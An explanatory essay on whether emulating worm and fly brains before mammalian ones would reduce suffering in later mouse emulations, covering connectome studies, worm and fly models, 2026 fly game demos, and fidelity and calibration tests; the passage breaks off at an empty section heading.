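# Whether practising brain emulation on worms and flies reduces suffering in later mammalian emulations

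## The proposal to practise on small brains first

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a particular nervous system does by running the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and probably no more than 5,000 including overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Many scientists want to learn how perception and memory arise from neural circuits, clinicians would like to test treatments on emulations before giving them to patients, and some people hope for AI systems whose architecture is closer to that of the human brain. So far researchers have incomplete models of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, zebrafish larvae and the fruit fly, along with models of small pieces of rodent cortex, but nobody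 has emulated a whole mouse brain.

If someone tries to emulate a mammalian brain, the first attempts will very probably go wrong, and an emulated mouse might be able to suffer. So the order of the work may matter morally. Researchers could follow a practice-first order, perfecting their methods on worms and flies before they run any mammalian emulation. The question is whether this would spare later emulated mammals any suffering.

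### How researchers make an emulation

Researchers start by recording a living animal's neurons while it senses things and moves, usually with calcium imaging or electrodes. In calcium imaging, they give the neurons a fluorescent indicator that lights up with activity. This lets them watch very many cells at once, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes record spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Recording alone shows which neurons are active together. To find out which neurons drive which, researchers also use optogenetics, switching chosen neurons on or off with light and watching how the rest of the network responds.

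Researchers then map the wiring, which destroys the brain. They fix it chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Electron microscopy shows shape very well but chemistry badly, so the map mostly lacks the molecular information a modeller would need to work out how strong a given synapse is or what a given receptor does.

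To build the model, modellers choose equations for its neurons. A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also tracks the ion channels that produce the spike. The connectome shows which neurons connect, and the recordings help to set parameters such as synaptic strengths. Where no recordings exist, modellers have to infer these parameters from structure, which leaves many of them almost unconstrained.

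Last, the modellers connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory input drives the neurons and the neurons drive the muscles. They check the results against the animal's behaviour and against recordings they held back from the fitting. Every mismatch points to something they left out or got wrong, and they go back and measure it.

This last step matters most for welfare. A run is one execution of an emulation from start to stop, and a faulty run is one in which the model's structure is wrong, its numerical values are off, or its activity breaks down altogether. The method depends on learning from faulty runs, so a project can't avoid them entirely, but researchers can reduce their number and choose the species in which most of them happen.

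### Emulation and simulation

A model can match an animal's behaviour without working the way its brain does. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reserve the word "emulation" for models that do work the same way, and they define the distinction strictly. Suppose a brain's state *x* changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the brain produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with its own state *X* and rule *F* simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

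Taken literally, that standard is too high for any brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the run looks like something the original could have done. By this test, a fault is roughly a departure larger than the animal's natural variation.

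Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write new entries in the writer's voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A model with as many neurons as a human brain is not necessarily an emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay for general readers, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each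 neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is only a loose simulation.

Anyone who worries about suffering will probably worry more about emulations if they assume that suffering depends more on what goes on inside a system than on its outward behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, "mind emulation", for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", but they leave open how anyone would tell that a model had reached that point.

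### The size of the step from fly to mouse

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the multiples, which are ratios of those figures. The storage column gives the amount of raw data produced by imaging the tissue at a resolution of 10 nanometres, about the resolution needed to trace every connection.

| Species | Neurons | Multiple of the row above | Storage for one scan |
|---|---|---|---|
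| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | – | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 470 | about 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 | about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 | 2–2.8 zettabytes (over two billion terabytes) |

A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons, close to the number in a fly. Neuron counts are a fair guide to the cost of emulating a brain but a poor guide to much else. About 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and fewer than 9 million are in the neocortex, so the total doesn't show which abilities the brain has.

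The cost of mapping a connectome falls every few years, but mapping a mouse's would still be very expensive. Tracing one neuron of the original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500, and recent zebrafish projects have cut that to roughly $100. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press estimates only about five years and $100 million, based on newer imaging and tracing methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain.

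### The case for detail first

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend two lines of work. The first, which they call "detail-first", is to measure activity, wiring and molecular make-up as fully as possible in the same individual animals, using three small species, the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly. Researchers could then test which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether a model can leave out glial cells or the slow chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. The second is to develop technology for mammals: cheaper connectomes, computers with enough memory and fast enough links between processors, and ways to infer what a neuron does from how it looks.

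The strongest scientific reason for starting small is the need to infer function from structure. Tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells in the mouse to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, 1 to 2% of the total, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record them all. A mouse emulation will therefore have to derive most of its parameters from structure, and the rules for doing so have to come from animals in which researchers can measure both structure and function.

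The other reason is funding. Zanichelli and colleagues think validated emulations of small animals will be important for "guiding and justifying" the large investments that mammalian projects need, and they expect success in the mouse to lead to massive investment in human-scale work.

This strategy lowers a financial risk, that of spending a great deal on a mouse emulation that does not work. Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not examine questions of ethics or consciousness. Their strategy also does not strictly put practice first, because its two prongs run in parallel and it sets no test that the emulation of one species must pass before work on the next may start. Such a test would be hard to write today because, as they complain, the field has no standard criteria for judging the quality of an emulation.

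### The order of species in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom had already put the species in order of size. They divide the work into two phases. In the first phase, researchers develop the basic capabilities and work out how much detail an emulation needs, mostly using partial scans and partial models. The second phase begins once an automated pipeline can turn a tissue sample into a running model, and its main task is to scale up. The milestones run from a eutelic organism (one with a fixed number of cells, like *C. elegans*) through an invertebrate that can learn, such as a snail or an insect, to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human.

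At the invertebrate milestone, experimenters could train the animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation still responds as trained. The mouse or rat emulation would test whether the method works on mammalian anatomy. The larger mammal emulation would test how well the process preserves memory, skills and individuality. An "investigation of safety concerns" first appears in the list of milestones at this stage, but the list doesn't specify the concerns. If the order were designed around welfare, that investigation would come before the first mouse or rat emulation.

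Sandberg and Bostrom also allow that the worm stage may prove unnecessary and that the first emulated organism may be a more complex invertebrate. When they discuss which animals to choose, they weigh existing knowledge, research communities, likely funding, academic impact and practical convenience. The workshop that led to the roadmap deliberately left ethics for another occasion.

They assume that a team can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, provided that it has a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which they interact. This matters for welfare because, if they are right, a team could one day run a mouse emulation without being able to explain why it behaves as it does, let alone tell whether a strange pattern of activity is a harmless glitch or something like pain.

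### The welfare argument

Both documents put small brains first for methodological and financial reasons. The welfare argument for the same order is a reconstruction with five premises.

1. Early runs of any emulation will be faulty.
2. Faulty runs of mammalian emulations may involve suffering.
3. Worm and fly runs involve much less suffering than mammalian runs.
4. Researchers can find and fix many of the faults in worm and fly emulations.
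5. The fixes carry over to mammalian emulations.

Therefore, practising on worms and flies first lowers the total amount of suffering.

The first premise is the safest. Sandberg and Bostrom expect trial and error to play a large part in finding out how much detail is enough. According to Asimov Press, no existing model has all the components that an emulation plausibly needs, which include the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with experience. The second premise is the most contested, but it requires only a modest probability that an emulated mouse would feel something, which is enough to make the matter serious if there are many runs.

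The third premise could be about single runs or about totals. One faulty fly run may well be far less bad than one faulty mouse run, if it is bad at all. But a worm model runs on an ordinary home computer and a fly-sized one on a single graphics processor, so thousands of people could run them as often as they like. The argument works only if the practice runs are less bad in total, which is a stronger claim.

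Emulations of small animals are easier to check against the real brain, which supports the fourth premise. Modellers who can observe more of the real brain will notice more errors in the emulation. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons at once and about 80% of the larval zebrafish's. The fly's brain is harder to image because it contains air-filled tubes that distort the picture, but experimenters can switch individual types of fly neuron on and off more precisely than in other species.

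The argument then depends on the fifth premise, which concerns transfer, the extent to which a fault fixed in one species' emulation stays fixed in another's. There is some reason to doubt that transfer is high. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves list the worm's differences from mammals among its drawbacks, including that many of its neurons signal by graded changes in voltage, whereas mammalian neurons mostly fire spikes. If transfer were close to zero, practice would add a little suffering in worms and flies, if they can suffer, and prevent almost none in mice.

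According to the rival view, the order of species only changes when the harm begins, because nearly all of it would come from the later mouse and human emulations, which will happen anyway. Practice might even increase the harm, since a convincing fly emulation could persuade funders to pay for a mouse emulation.

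## Fidelity errors in worm and fly models

The welfare argument assumes that researchers can find and fix many faults in worm and fly emulations before anyone tries to emulate a mouse. How hard that is depends on the kind of fault. A fidelity error is a difference between model and animal caused by something missing or wrong in the model's structure, whereas a calibration failure is a wrong numerical value in a model whose structure may be right.

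The worm neuron RID makes only a few weak synapses onto other neurons, but it also releases peptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue and act on cells RID does not touch. A model in which neurons communicate only through synapses has a fidelity error, because it cannot transmit RID's peptide signal however the synapse strengths are adjusted. Calibration failures can arise with ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through a neuron's membrane. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's channels directly, so modellers often borrow values from other species. A model may then include the right channel but let too much current through it.

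In principle, modellers can tell calibration errors from structural ones by refitting the model. If some set of parameter values makes the model match the animal, including in new tests, the error was in calibration. If none does, the structure is probably missing something. But a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the data despite a structural fault. For example, modellers may strengthen a synapse until it compensates for a missing peptide. The model will then match the recordings used for fitting, and the error will appear only when someone tests it on something else.

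### What the wiring map hides in the worm

The best evidence on how much a connectome leaves out comes from a Princeton study, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers activated single neurons in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons responded. The worms were bred to carry the genes for both optogenetics and calcium imaging, and coloured labels helped identify each neuron. The researchers held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at one neuron while imaging the rest.

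In this way they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They averaged each pair's response over the 30 seconds after the pulse, and called the pair "functionally connected" only if the responses were consistent enough to rule out chance. They required similarly strong evidence to call a pair non-connected, and left the rest undecided. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met the standard for connection. A functional connection includes every route, direct or indirect, by which a signal gets from one neuron to the other.

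Neurons with a synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected. To predict neurons' responses from the wiring, including indirect routes, the team built a model of the network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Then they activated the model's neurons one at a time, as they had done in the worms.

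Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model predicted the strength of each response very badly. Its R², which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was negative, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Randi and colleagues then ran something close to the refitting test. They fitted the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements but added no connections absent from the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor. Wrong strengths and signs therefore explain part of the gap, and some of the remainder is probably structural. This inference isn't certain, because the team kept other assumptions fixed, such as those about timescales, and they acknowledge that errors there would also contribute to the mismatch.

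The team suspected that extrasynaptic signalling accounted for the missing structure. In this kind of signalling, neurons release peptides and some other transmitters from small packets called dense-core vesicles, and the contents diffuse through the fluid between cells. Electron micrographs don't show where these signals go. The team repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the release of these vesicles. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their signals agreed better with the wiring-based model than those of normal worms did.

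Stimulating RID gave the clearest result. In worms with working vesicles, three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) responded strongly, although the wiring-based model predicted no response. In the mutants, the responses shrank or vanished. RID has no direct synapses onto any of the three, and the shortest indirect routes depend on single-contact synapses found in only one of four mapped worms. All three types do have receptors for RID's peptides.

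A wider search found 53 pairs that were connected in normal worms and non-connected in the mutants, which makes them candidates for purely extrasynaptic communication. Their signals travelled about as fast as those of other pairs, so a modeller can't treat peptides only as a slow background influence. Fifty-three is small next to 1,310, but it is probably an underestimate, since the search would miss pairs that communicate by both synapse and peptide. But even the mutants fitted the wiring-based model poorly, so these vesicles can't account for the whole mismatch. Some of it may come from changes in the worm's internal state or differences between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

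The numbers warrant caution because the extra genes made the worms sluggish. They moved at 0.02 millimetres per second on average, against 0.15 for ordinary worms, and could hardly move at all during the recordings. A healthier, crawling worm might use connections that were inactive then. The RID result is safer than most because the normal worms and the mutants carried the same extra genes and differed in their vesicles. It also doesn't depend on the assumptions in the wiring-based model, since the difference is visible in the recordings themselves.

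This is good evidence for part of the welfare argument. The animal was small enough for researchers to stimulate nearly every neuron in its head, which nobody could do in a mouse, and this let them find a kind of signal that the connectome omits. Whether the same signal matters as much in mammals is a separate question.

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the worm's wiring that had taken 15 years to make and combined sections from five animals. Forty years later, models based on it still reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours.

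OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, is one of the most comprehensive worm models. It links a model of the nervous system to a simulated body that can crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues describe information as flowing only from the neurons to the body, though work on adding sensory feedback is under way. The simulated worm doesn't yet find food by smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn.

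Worm emulation isn't held back by a lack of computing power. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran OpenWorm-derived models, including one with all 302 neurons, on a single Intel chip designed for spiking networks. The models ran 514 to 1,211 times faster than on the conventional simulator. The researchers compared the chip's output with the conventional simulator's, which tests whether the two machines run the same model alike, not whether the model resembles a worm. Every neuron in the chip version is an integrate-and-fire unit, which spikes, although most of the worm's neurons probably don't. The comparison wouldn't reveal this error if both machines made it.

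BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, completes the feedback loop that OpenWorm left open. The simulated worm senses its surroundings, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. It moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The neurons are much more detailed than in most models, with 14 types of ion channel, and the team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings.

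However, BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, and the zigzag is the only movement it covers. Zhao's team also didn't hold the synapses strictly to what biologists know about their neurotransmitters. They used an optimisation procedure to find synaptic values that made the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is partly built in. Given what Randi and colleagues found, some of the fitted synapses may be making up for signals that the real worm sends by peptide. If so, the model produces roughly the right activity through the wrong mechanism, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it would be a simulation rather than an emulation in that respect, however detailed its neurons are.

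Worm models mainly lack data. No large set of recordings covers at least 90% of the worm's neurons, partly because its soft body bends and stretches, which makes neurons hard to track. Researchers couldn't switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and their measurements are scattered across many laboratories in different formats. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an attempt by Simeon's team to do without biological detail by training general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. To predict 180 time steps ahead instead of about 20, the team would need some 8,400 worms. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed the more direct approach of stimulating every neuron in turn and measuring its effects until researchers can describe what each one does. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

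Some modellers have begun to test their models against the Princeton atlas. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the modellers stimulated a core set of simulated neurons one at a time and mapped the responses in the same format as the measured map. This is a better test than comparing overall movement because it examines activity inside the model.

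But the fourth premise requires fixing faults as well as finding them. Randi and colleagues published their atlas in November 2023, and almost two years later Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides at all. At the moment, worm research would give a mouse project a warning about peptides but no tested method for modelling them.

### The fly demos of September 2026

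On 3 September 2026 *Cell* published the connectome of an adult male fruit fly, produced by the Janelia Research Campus, the University of Cambridge and Google Research. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the first map of a whole insect central nervous system. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections in the brain, the optic lobes, which process vision, and the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the team compared this map with an earlier female one and found 262 types of neuron that occur in only one sex and another 114 that occur in both but are wired differently. A fly model built from the female map and tested on male behaviour would therefore have some fidelity errors from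 the start.

The nerve cord lets researchers trace signals from the eyes to the neurons that drive the muscles, and connect the model to a simulated body. Within days, programmers were connecting it to other software. On 6 September Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, announced that he was training the simulated fly to play the shooting game Doom. His program converts the brightness of each frame into input for 3,335 of the fly's light-sensing cells and the colour into input for another 811. It then translates the resulting activity of about 166,700 simulated neurons into turns, steps and shots. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment signal.

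Other people had the fly play Super Mario 64, dance to "YMCA" in response to four tones, move about in Minecraft, and park a car. The parking took hundreds of failed attempts, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a republished New York Times report. Jessica Paquette, who made the Mario demo, wrote that its code was entirely "vibe coded", meaning that an AI wrote it to her instructions. Her video shows Mario jumping and bumping into walls, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026).

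Wormuth said his fly had managed to kill an enemy, but he didn't think it had learned that this was the aim. After thousands of rounds it still wasn't surviving. *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reports that an earlier version had failed his tests of whether the model could acquire a conditioned reflex.

For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault, who writes a newsletter on neuroscience and AI, looked for the source code behind the fly demos. In most cases where he found it, the demo did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One popular video showed the fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its maker said the model was overtrained on a single track and failed on others, and Mineault notes that it makes little use of what the fly sees. He writes that "the connectome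 is beside the point" in other projects, which put a flexible trained "policy" on top of the connectome or trained the system through it.

A policy here is extra software that takes the activity of the simulated neurons as input and learns which button to press. A network of 166,000 neurons, fed with game images, produces so many different signals that the software can probably find a useful combination however the neurons are wired. Training through the connectome can also change the strengths of the connections. After enough training, the strengths suit the game, and there is no reason to think they match the fly's. Mineault contrasts the game-playing demos with Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which instead took its connection strengths from synapse counts and a single adjustable constant.

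The demos don't deserve harsh criticism, since people made them mostly for fun. But the same thing could happen in a serious project whose funding depends on passing a test. A false pass occurs when a model meets a behavioural test for reasons that have little to do with the animal's nervous system. If a practice-first policy required convincing fly behaviour before work on mice could start, a team could meet that requirement with a good trained control policy and go on to mice with its fidelity errors still in place. That might be worse than having no test, because people would trust the result.

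Poor performance at Doom is weak evidence of fidelity errors in a fly model, since real flies don't play it. A fair behavioural test would use things flies do, such as walking, feeding and grooming.

A trained model can still be useful. *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, a talk abstract on the NeurIPS conference site, describes a model of the fly's visual system that predicts how neurons respond in the living brain. The speaker reports that the predictions are highly accurate, although its builders measured only the connectivity of a dead brain. Unlike in the games, the modellers compared the activity inside the model with the activity inside a fly, which is much harder to match by accident than a button press.

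### Checks that expose a false pass

The most direct check on a model like the Doom fly is to scramble its wiring and see whether anything changes. The version below reconstructs, for fly models, a control that network researchers use. The connectome is a matrix *A*, in which *A*(*i*, *j*) is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Each step swaps the targets of two randomly chosen connections. If they run from *j* to *i* and from *l* to *k*, then *j* now connects to *k* and *l* to *i*. This repeats until almost every connection has moved. Each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but its partners are random.

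Training the same policy from scratch on scrambled networks, for as long as on the real one, and comparing the scores tests whether the real wiring produces the behaviour. If the real network scores near the middle of 100 scrambled ones, its wiring isn't what produces the behaviour. If it beats 99 of them, something about which neuron connects to which probably matters.

Comparisons between real and scrambled wiring depend on how the connections are swapped. If excitatory connections are swapped with inhibitory ones, the scrambled networks may fall silent or fire uncontrollably, and the real wiring will do better for that reason alone. It is better to swap excitatory connections only with excitatory ones, and inhibitory only with inhibitory. If connections are swapped only within the same pair of cell types, the scrambled fly may keep most of its real organisation, and the real wiring will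 look less important than it is. Researchers would do best to run several versions. Even if the real wiring clearly does better, this shows only that the wiring contributes. Randi and colleagues' wiring-based model of the worm carried real information about which responses would be large, but it was still a poor model.

Silencing tests whether the animal and the model lose the same abilities when the same neuron is switched off. In BAAIWorm, removing the synapses or the electrical junctions between cells disturbed the network's activity and impaired forward movement. This is a useful but rather weak test, since most models would do worse with their connections removed. A stronger test predicts a particular loss, such as the one in *unc-31* worms. If modellers add peptide signals to a worm model and then turn them off, URX, ADL and AWB should respond much less to RID or not at all, while many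 other connections work as before. A model that had been using a strengthened synapse in place of the peptide would fail this test.

The third check is to test the model in situations it wasn't trained on. If a fly model trained to play Beat Saber fails on a new track, it has learned only the track it was trained on. Zanichelli and colleagues report a more careful version of this check for larval zebrafish, in which Immer's team trained a model on recordings of one fish's brain during eight kinds of task and tested it on a ninth. On the ninth task, the model predicted the next moment of activity better than activity further ahead. Such tests are easy to run for worms and flies because researchers can easily collect more behaviour. However, a test may be weaker than it seems if the "new" situation closely resembles the training data.

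### Batteries of fidelity tests

No single check is enough, so it makes sense to use many. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose this for emulations of people. They work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, and they assume that such emulations will eventually exist. They ask how to choose among the many possible versions, because every extra detail costs money and takes computing time. They define fidelity as the degree to which the emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the person whose brain was scanned, and they want standard tests to measure it.

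Some proposed fidelity tests would compare the emulated network's activity with the original's, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, which neurons are active together, and how the network responds to an outside stimulus. Others would compare the whole individual's performance on mazes, memory tasks, language, motor skills and recall of particular personal memories. The emulation should match the original rather than perform well, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. A fly emulation that could do things a real fly can't, such as master the video game Doom, would also be suspect.

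They also want to check that each test gives consistent results when repeated and measures what it is meant to measure. They suggest running alternative versions of the model for comparison, for instance with a different time step. This is similar to scrambling the wiring, although they have in mind faults in how the computer runs the model. Too long a time step, for example, can make neurons fire in synchrony when they shouldn't.

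Much of a test battery designed for human emulations would need rewriting for small animals. A worm can't take a vocabulary test, and measures based on spikes are of little use for neurons that mostly don't spike. Small animals are easier to test in other ways, because researchers can study many individuals, stimulate neurons one by one and compare mutants with normal animals, none of which they could do on this scale with people. A battery for worms could include the entire Princeton atlas.

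Linssen and Koene admit that nobody knows which tests in such batteries are strictly necessary or which scores would be good enough. They conclude that even a comprehensive battery is a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity, partly because models with different internal workings can produce the same results on any finite set of tests. A failed test can therefore reveal a fault, but a model that passes them all may still have faults. A pass condition for moving from flies to mice would have the same limit.

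Tests of a model can also miss errors that nobody thought to check for. Before Randi and colleagues' experiments at Princeton, a sensible set of tests for a worm model might have covered crawling, steering towards food and the overall pattern of brain activity. A model with no peptides could have done quite well on all of these. Randi and colleagues found how many signals travel outside the synapses because they measured nearly everything in the head instead of running a fixed set of tests.

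## Calibration failures and crashes

A model with every neuron, synapse and peptide in the right place can still have a calibration failure, meaning that some of its parameters have the wrong values. A wrong value may have no noticeable effect, or it may cause a crash, in which the whole network fires uncontrollably or falls silent. Practice on flies can spare later mouse emulations faulty runs only if modellers learn which parameters matter and how to set them correctly.

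### The numbers a connectome lacks

Models of the whole fly brain usually consist of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Such a neuron has a single voltage, *v*, which between spikes follows the rule

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

*V* is the resting voltage, to which the neuron returns when it gets no input. The term −(*v* − *V*) pulls the voltage back toward rest, as if charge were leaking out of the cell. The membrane time constant, *T*, sets the speed of the leak. Without input, any displacement from rest shrinks to about 37% of its size in a time *T*. The term *g* is the input from other neurons, in millivolts. If *g* held steady, the voltage would settle at *V* + *g*.

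When *v* reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron spikes. The program then resets the voltage and holds it there for a short "refractory" period. After a delay, the spike changes the *g* of each neuron it connects to by an amount called the connection's weight, which is positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. That input then fades according to d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*, where *τ* is a second time constant.

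Of these quantities, a connectome helps determine only the weight, and only partly. It gives synapse counts but not strengths, and as Mineault points out, it also lacks the delays and the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers must find the threshold, resting voltage, both time constants and refractory period elsewhere. They also need the sign of each connection, which software can predict, with some errors, by identifying the transmitter from electron micrographs.

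### One set of numbers for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled in missing parameters by giving all 127,400 neurons in their model the same values. Mineault calls models of this kind "YOLO sims".

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV | earlier fly studies |
| Threshold | −45 mV | earlier fly studies |
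| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | earlier fly studies |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | earlier fly studies |
| Decay time of synaptic input | 5 ms | earlier fly studies |
| Delay between neurons | 1.8 ms | earlier fly studies |
| Synapses per connection | varies | connectome |
| Sign of connection | + or − | predicted transmitter |
| Weight of one synapse | 0.275 mV | adjusted by the team |

A connection's weight is its synapse count times its sign times 0.275 mV. By the equations above, one spike through one excitatory synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV. A resting neuron must rise 7 mV to fire, so it needs spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment, or a steady stream through fewer.

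The team set the constant to 0.275 mV based on one reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team chose the value so that MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired at 100 spikes per second. They then used the same value for all their main predictions, including those for a separate circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae.

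Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded and eight activated MN9. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the weights at random.

In the largest test, experimenters used light to activate 106 cell types in live flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it ruled out, 4 also caused movement. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but because only 14 types caused movement, predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92.

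The predictions that went against expectation are better evidence. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, except when the sugar signal was strong. In live flies, activating them reduced feeding responses to a weak sugar solution but did not abolish responses to a strong one. In the grooming circuit, two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to a cell, aBN1, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the connectome, one would expect both groups to activate aBN1, but in the model only the first did so strongly, and calcium imaging in flies gave the same result.

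Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the 106-type test. This is very good for a model with one adjustable number.

Several of the failures involve neurons' resting activity. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire all the time, and inhibitory neurons can act by quieting them. In flies, activating the Phantom cell type causes feeding movements. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, which otherwise holds back the neurons that drive MN9. In the model, that second cell is already silent, so activating Phantom changes nothing. Modellers could add a background current to make each neuron fire at its natural resting rate, but this would require up to 127,400 more numbers that the connectome doesn't supply.

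The model was wrong about a cell type called Usnea for another reason. Usnea is important for feeding in flies but appeared unimportant in the model. When the team reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to make peptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. The fly model therefore seems to have the same fidelity error as worm models that leave out peptides. It also leaves out the shapes of neurons, the electrical junctions between them, neurons that don't spike, and internal states such as hunger. It treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as simply excitatory. The team doesn't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and relies only on broad differences between conditions.

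The team also tested changes to the 0.275 mV constant. Lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. Calibration is harder than these figures suggest, because the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate for each change, and the lower constant still greatly weakened MN9's response to water. The team had also assumed that neurons releasing glutamate, about a quarter of the total, are inhibitory. Making these neurons excitatory instead did more damage than changing the constant. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

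The model may tolerate a wrong constant partly because so few of its neurons are active. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 200 Hz, only 455 neurons respond. Signals probably pass from taste neurons to motor neurons in a few steps, without triggering much of the brain's internal feedback. Modellers are now trying the untrained approach on more of the nervous system, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), and a wrong constant may matter more where more neurons are active together.

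### Fitting the numbers to a task

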